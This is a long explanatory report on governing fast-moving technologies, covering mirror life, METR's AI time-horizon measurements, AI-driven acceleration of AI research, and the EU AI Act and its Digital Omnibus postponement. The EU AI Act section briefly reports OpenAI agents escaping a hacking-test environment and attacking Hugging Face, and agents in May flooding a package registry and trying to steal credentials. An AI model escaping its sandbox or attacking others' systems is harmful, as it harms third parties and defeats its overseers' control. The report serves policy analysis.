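Individual mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. The Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by organisers of a 2026 meeting on the subject, cites etelcalcetide, a medicine for dialysis patients made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. The danger would come from a complete mirror organism that could reproduce.

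In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries described that danger in *Science*. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) summarises their argument. Immune systems recognise invading bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to bacteria whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack them either. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had once hoped to make such organisms. Common Dreams reported that one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working on a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks.

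The warning is an extrapolation from known biology. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and nobody can be sure it would spread widely unless someone makes one. In the 1970s, by contrast, researchers could begin with weakened bacteria and loosen the rules as they learned. A RAND study, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that adaptive governance offers little protection here, because there may be few early warnings and it could be too late to act once the first experiment succeeds. Scientists can still test some things safely, such as how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules.

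In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, recommended a global forum to agree on red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium. On 20 July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, through a footnote in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Like NIH in 1976, the government is relying on its power as a funder. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life-science money for up to five years, but stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

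No binding global ban on mirror life exists. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is preparing recommendations on where to place restrictions. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be trying to make a mirror organism, though the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects in the past. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years. Advances in building ordinary cells from scratch, or more capable AI, could shorten that time.

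Some of the conditions of 1974 are present again. Few laboratories could attempt to build a mirror bacterium, and a living one has little obvious commercial value. But research money now comes from many governments and companies, and a ban would have to last indefinitely. Scientists can easily name the organism that nobody should build, but they disagree about which experiments to ban, since the steps towards it include research on useful drugs and synthetic cells. The Singapore organisers propose closer scrutiny as projects combine more of the capabilities needed to build one.

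### Comparisons with AI

Writers on AI often cite Asilomar as a precedent for restraint. After several heads of AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argued that scientific rivals may hold back but commercial rivals rarely do. The companies are competing for markets and for stock-market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the biologists of 1974 had no product to sell. A slowdown would also need rival companies and countries to cooperate, and no single funder is in the position NIH was in.

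Another difference, according to Issues in Science and Technology, is that AI has already left the laboratory. Police forces, employers and schools use systems such as facial recognition, and voluntary pauses have rarely been enough once a powerful technology has reached that stage. In 1974 the biologists could stop the experiments they feared by agreeing among themselves, because nobody outside their laboratories yet depended on the results.

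## How fast AI is changing and spreading

Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, whereas more than a billion people already use AI, and companies keep making it more capable. It helps to measure separately how fast AI's capabilities improve, how fast people and firms adopt it, and how fast work and institutions change as a result. According to 2026 figures, capabilities are improving much faster than firms are adopting AI, and gains in output are even harder to find.

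### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

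P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter than h. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent.

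A two-hour horizon means that a model has about even odds overall on tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The odds vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

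Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (January 2026) had estimated the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. The research group Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

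METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger specialists on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

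Models do less well when the work requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), comes closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence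 that AI is also improving at tasks that a computer cannot mark, although the best model still fell short on most of the projects.

### Uptake

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Few technologies have reached so many people so quickly. But someone who asks one question a week counts the same in these totals as someone who uses AI all day.

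Firms are adopting AI more slowly. In April 2026, the US Census Bureau found that 19.8 per cent of American businesses had used AI in some part of their work in the previous two weeks. The figure in October 2025 was 10 per cent, but the bureau was then asking only about AI used in producing goods and services, so the increase does not mean that adoption doubled in six months. Under the old wording, the share had risen by four percentage points in a year.

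*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on large companies. It used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 to 5, based on what the company wrote about AI in its annual filings to the US securities regulator, which companies are legally forbidden to falsify. In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies had built AI deeply into their business and another 10 per cent used it in production. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5 per cent. Two-thirds of the deep adopters were technology companies. The data end in 2025, so they miss any change caused by the much stronger models of 2026.

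Yu and colleagues offer several reasons for the delay. Many business processes need more accuracy than AI has so far provided. Managers have to reorganise work and retrain staff, which can cost money before it brings any return. A company also has to consider its suppliers and customers, because an error by its AI system can spread to them.

### Effects on work

The effects of AI should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled on average, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

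Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to try it, and AI has sped up those steps less than it has sped up coding. Some of the extra code may also have gone into improving existing products or into firms' internal tools, which a count of releases would miss.

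Yu and colleagues found no significant link between adopting AI and revenue per employee at large companies. Profit margins followed a J-shaped curve, dipping at the early stages of adoption and rising among deep adopters. These are correlations, and profitable companies may simply be better able to afford AI.

### The normal-technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that history should lead people to expect such delays. They classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word did not mean unimportant. They argued that advances in AI methods, the development of products using those methods, and the adoption of those products each proceed at their own pace. Adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits, so they expected the largest economic effects to take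 decades.

Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electric power. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to expand their use of such tools gradually.

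The rapid growth of ChatGPT is an obvious objection to the claim that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that access had spread quickly because it required only a web browser, and that most users spent little time with the tools. The figures for firms support their view so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor looked at a period when AI could do much less.

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani updated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's results on judgement support the claim that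 there is a gap, but the rise in the Remote Labor Index and the better ratings of newer models make it less clear that the gap is growing.

### AI in AI research

The obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in a hospital or a bank are much weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers. This is why much of the disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can then speed up the next round of development.

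In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed ways to track that pace. It estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without people in any area. The estimate is based on ratings that Anthropic's own models gave to internal records such as Slack messages. It also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research, which could stay the same even if Claude led a quarter of it.

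Between August and October, METR tried to measure how fast AI is improving by examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 people there. According to its report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

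Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

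Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time is staff work and half is waiting for computers to run experiments. If the staff work took a twelfth as long and the waiting did not change, the project would go about 1.8 times as fast.

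Measures of code output also need careful interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In an analysis for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated that each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091 before, but the difference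 was not statistically significant. The new Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Google's leaders have given a different account. In the same week as the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab may have changed between October and November, or he may have used the term loosely to mean any help from AI. He gave no measurements, so the October report remains the better evidence for the period it covers.

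The numbers from Google and Anthropic conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Google's index rose about 30 per cent faster after April than before. A difference of that size over six months could be chance, or it could be a real acceleration near the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The figures are consistent with a larger speed-up at Anthropic and a modest one, or none, at Google.

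OpenAI falls somewhere between them. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI believed AI was meaningfully speeding up its research, but expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

### Benchmarks and real work

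Naam mainly objects that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. On real tasks, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the work would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

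The gap is smaller at the 50 per cent level that METR usually quotes. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the remaining difference comes from the people used for comparison. METR's specialists start each task with no background on the project, like a new freelancer. An employee who knows the project may finish the task several times faster, so the same model appears to have a much shorter horizon when measured against the employee's time. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, as METR points out.

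OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of work they could handle more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled.

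Naam's argument about reliability is stronger. He found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher effort if its mistakes are easy to spot, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished may need substantial correction. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring model training to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs models for users. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

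### How much time institutions have

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have years to respond in most fields, and decades in some. Hospitals, banks and schools would adopt AI one use at a time, and regulators could examine each use as it arrives, as they do with drugs. But institutions may not use that time well. American factories spread over decades, yet Ogburn estimated that workers' compensation laws came about half a century too late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore call for institutional reform now, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

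Those who expect AI to take over AI research think institutions may have only months to act. After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland feared humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Most new laws take longer than that to pass. If METR's trend continued for the two years a law might need, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold. On this view, those who can act in time are mainly the companies and officials who already have the necessary powers.

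The forecast is fragile because it relies more on METR's report than on any other source, and most of that report's best evidence is secret. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks is not evidence against the forecast, since AI companies could automate their own research while the rest of the economy changed slowly. How much time institutions have would then depend on the type of harm. A flawed diagnostic system injures patients only where clinics use it, so slow adoption limits the damage. But a model that can break into computer networks could do serious harm with only a handful of users, or even before its developer released it. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, advises against any plan that needs more time than that or that fails if the decisive events come later.

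## The EU AI Act: a law amended before it fully applied

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, took more than three years to amend and pass it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, six days before the largest group of duties was due to begin, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed many of them.

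The table lists the main steps alongside what AI could do at the time. Most entries give METR's 50 per cent time horizon. The figures before 2025 are approximate, and METR measured the last figure on a newer and harder set of tasks.

| Date | The law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs; time horizon of several seconds |
| November 2022 | Parliament and Council are still working on their positions | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; horizon under a minute |
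| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with new rules for general-purpose models | GPT-4; roughly five minutes |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 10 to 20 minutes |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | About an hour (March) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5; about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| July 2026 | Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties | OpenAI's agents escape a test and break into another company's systems |
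| December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps applies | Up to 27 hours (November) |

### Risk categories and general-purpose models

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the original bans, which include social scoring, emotion detection at work or school, and collecting online images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses are the next tier down, and include hiring, credit assessment, education and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI in chatbots and deepfakes, and it places few or no duties on most other uses.

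Sorting systems by use was meant to help the law last. A rule about hiring software applies to any program that ranks job applicants, whatever technique its makers used. But a chatbot can rank applicants, explain algebra and write malicious code, so it cannot be classified by a single use. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Companies that provide these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. For models with "systemic risk", they must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents.

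The late addition left a gap in the rules on incidents. Legislators had defined a "serious incident" with ordinary AI systems in mind, and they did not adapt the definition for models. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did no physical damage, so on a narrow reading of the definition OpenAI had no duty to report it.

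The Commission had already tried to close this gap quickly by issuing guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so companies can still dispute how far the duty to report extends. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It did not report the May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages and some of them tried to steal users' credentials.

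### The computing threshold

Legislators needed a way to identify the models with systemic risk, and they chose computing power. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need:

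6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

Computing power has the advantage that developers know it early, because they reserve computers before they train a model, whereas nobody can test what the model does until it exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. They may argue that their model is an exception.

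The threshold can misclassify models in both directions. As computing gets cheaper, more companies pass it with unremarkable models. Better training methods also let developers build strong models below it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of R1, a leading reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the underlying model. That model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same formula its training compute was about a third of the threshold. Under Recital 111, the Commission may individually designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

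The Commission can also change the threshold by itself. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which dated from 2023, and the Commission had still not committed to an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up. Raising the threshold would relieve companies with ordinary models but leave more models like DeepSeek's below it, so a single number cannot correct both errors.

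### What the EU has revised

The Commission can move the threshold by delegated act, which lets it change specified parts of a law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. The Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses the same way, but moving the dates on which duties began required a new law.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached agreement in May, and the law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting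 up national authorities. Companies rely on the standards to learn what "accurate" or "robust" means for a particular product. The Commission did not publish even draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may pass before the standards are ready.

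The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that sells one unit of a hiring system before December 2027 can keep selling that design without complying, unless it changes the design significantly. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to start selling hiring systems that may never have to meet the requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

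During negotiations on the Omnibus, legislators added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to outrage over images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into Musk's platform X over such images, under a separate law on online platforms. The timing suggests that the scandal did more to prompt the ban than the Commission's scheduled review of the list of bans, which the Act requires and the Omnibus's preamble mentions.

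The ban covers apps built to produce such images. It also covers other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if their providers lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble says safeguards should match the state of the art, so companies will have to improve them as techniques advance, even without a new law. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the investigation opened. That day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft.

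The EU has also relied on codes of practice, which independent experts, companies and other groups help to write. A provider of general-purpose models can sign the relevant code and use it to show compliance with the Act. Officials can revise a code faster than a statute. Under the code for general-purpose models, signatories are already asked to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. But signing is voluntary, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act.

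### Can a law on AI be future-proof?

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argues that the EU could not write a future-proof AI law, because AI acquires abilities that nobody can deduce from earlier versions and that drafters therefore cannot provide for in advance. He examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, for features that would help them adapt. About three-quarters required someone to collect data on their effects, but only one required real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. In all eight, only the Commission could start a revision. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission may propose changes when technology or risks change, but Schrepel objects that it is not required to.

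The rush to add general-purpose models supports his view of prediction, and the unrevised threshold supports his complaint about discretion. He makes a small error in writing that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them. Article 7(3) allows removal if a use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower overall protection.

Schrepel's general conclusion also goes further than his evidence. A survey of eight laws can show that those laws adapt poorly, but not that every rule about AI will quickly become outdated. The ban on emotion detection in schools concerns what a school may do to its pupils, and better models have not made it obsolete. Rules that depend on a technical measurement, like the computing threshold, are more likely to become outdated. Schrepel recognises this difference in his remedy, which would keep basic principles in statute and let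 officials update the technical details quickly.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) worry more about rules that last too long. Even a bad law is hard to repeal, because companies reorganise around it and some people come to profit from compliance work. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made largely irrelevant.

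The Omnibus is a weak test of this claim. Legislators changed the AI Act in about eight months, which is quick for the EU, but they mostly postponed duties that had not yet begun. Repealing those duties after companies had spent years complying might be much harder.

### The option value of waiting

The economic case for patience uses a concept from finance, the real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company unsure about a new factory may do better to wait for more information, even if building now looks profitable, because it cannot easily get its money back. Rinehart (2025) applies this reasoning to AI laws in *The Value of Waiting*. A legislature that defers a decision instead of acting now can learn which problems are real.

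Suppose a new AI product has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will do €100 million of harm unless a rule prevents it. The rule would cost companies €40 million, which they could not recover. After a year everyone will know whether the product is dangerous, and by then a dangerous product will have done €10 million of that harm.

| Choice | Loss if dangerous (€ million) | Loss if harmless (€ million) | Expected loss (€ million) |
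|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Regulate now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then regulate if dangerous | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 | 25 |

Regulating now is better than never regulating, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is better still, because it avoids the €40 million cost if the product turns out to be harmless.

The result changes if the harm becomes irreversible during the year. Suppose the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and thousands of people copy them. Regulators could not recall the copies a year later, so a dangerous product would cause the full €100 million of harm. The expected loss from waiting rises to €50 million, and regulating now becomes the better choice.

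In general, let *p* be the chance of danger, *C* the cost of the rule and *h* the harm that nobody can prevent or undo after the wait. If a later rule would still be worth its cost, waiting is better only when:

*p*(*h* + *C*) < *C*

In the example, waiting is better if *h* is below €40 million. If the chance of danger were only 10 per cent, waiting would be better until *h* reached €360 million. A small risk can therefore justify early action, but only if the irreversible harm is large compared with the cost of the rule.

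The argument for waiting also assumes that people will learn something by waiting and that an early rule is hard to undo. If legislators could repeal the rule after a year, when companies had spent only €10 million on it, regulating now would cost €40 million if the product was dangerous and €10 million if it was not. The expected loss would be €25 million, the same as for waiting. A rule that is easy to reverse also preserves choice, so much of the dispute depends on whether Dickinson and Frazier are right that statutes are hard to undo once passed.

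Rinehart concedes that waiting leaves companies uncertain about future rules. He replies to those who fear disaster that existing law already covers much of AI, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if someone still has the time and power to act, and he does not address in his essay harm that becomes irreversible before anyone acts.

The Omnibus roughly follows the options reasoning, although legislators gave other grounds for it. They postponed the duties for uses such as hiring, where standards were missing and a regulator can usually order a company to correct or withdraw a system. Such an order only partly reverses the harm, because an applicant rejected by a faulty system may never get that job. Legislators kept the original schedule for general-purpose models, which can do widespread damage quickly. The exemption for existing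 systems fits the reasoning less well, because it makes part of the delay permanent.

### Building capacity before making rules

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a middle course they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate. They would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard model weights against theft, and recruit far more experts. These measures would cost taxpayers money but put little burden on companies.

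They argue that waiting without preparing wastes the option. Hiring specialists, setting up secure channels for information and drafting flexible powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. In the numerical example, investing in capacity reduces the losses from waiting, because officials learn more during the year and can act sooner on what they find, which lowers *h*.

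Critics may reply that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and would rely on oversight by elected politicians. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use such powers against its opponents or against companies that displease it. This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the plan because well-informed officials who find an urgent danger may still have to wait for a legislature to let them stop it.

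The EU has the opposite problem, because its powers are broad but its staff is small. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give it enough permanent technical staff.

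The office used its powers for the first time in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the Act say its critics mistake a normal process for failure. Tasos Stampelos, who leads EU policy at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, called it "not perfect" but "very much needed" (NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*). He describes it as mainly a product-safety law. Such laws set requirements first, and standards and guidelines later explain how to meet them, so it is normal for the rules to be unfinished in the early years. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer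 the Omnibus through Parliament, said it extended some deadlines while preserving the Act's structure (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went further when enforcement began. She said that the most advanced models create risks on a new scale and that "Europe anticipated this development" (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Her claim is untrue of the 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for such models, but fairer as a description of the final Act. Legislators had added those rules more than two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When the attack happened, EU law already imposed a reporting duty, though an unclear one, and the EU had an office to receive the report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more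 kinds of harm than any current US state law on advanced AI.

The defenders' best argument is that laws take a long time to make. The Act took three years and four months to go from proposal to entry into force. If the EU had waited for the events of July 2026 and started the next month, a law made at the same speed would have entered into force in December 2029. This argument supports starting early on the rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office is already using. It is a weaker defence of the high-risk duties, which the EU wrote early and then postponed because it had not prepared the standards and authorities they needed.

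## Adaptive regulation: the ozone treaty and Utah's AI prescribing trials

When the technical standards for the EU's AI Act were late, legislators had to pass another law to postpone the duties that depended on them. Adaptive regulation is meant to make such changes routine by setting out from the start when officials will review new evidence and how they can change the rules in response. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer is its best-known success, and Utah is now trying a version of this approach on AI systems that prescribe medicines.

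### Rules built to change

Bennear and Wiener distinguish two ways to adapt a rule in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*. Under discretionary revision, which they call planned adaptation, a regulator studies the evidence and decides what to change. Under automatic revision, which they call intrinsic adaptation, the original rule states what will change and under what conditions, so nobody has to decide again. Either kind of revision can happen on a schedule or in response to events.

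| | Someone decides | The change is automatic |
|---|---|---|
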